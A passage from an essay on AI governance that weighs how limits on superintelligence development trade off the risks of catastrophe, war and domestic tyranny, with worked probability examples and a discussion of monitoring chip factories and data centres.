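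Racing could lead to tyranny too. Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it overwhelming power at home, making a coup much easier. A race would increase that risk because governments would develop the ASI quickly and in secret. The relevant measure is therefore a limit's net effect on the chance of tyranny.

Suppose that permanent tyranny would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, war would be half as bad, and a limit would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The benefit would then outweigh any rise in the chance of war of less than ten percentage points. If the limit also raised the chance of tyranny by four points, that threshold would fall to two points. If the limit cut the chance of catastrophe only from 1% to 0.5%, a half-point rise in the chance of tyranny would cancel the benefit even if the chance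 of war stayed the same.

Less intrusive monitoring would protect people's freedom but leave more room for hidden projects and make governments more suspicious of each other. A coalition could ease this trade-off by closely monitoring chip factories and large data centres and leaving smaller computers alone, but only while dangerous training required large numbers of chips.
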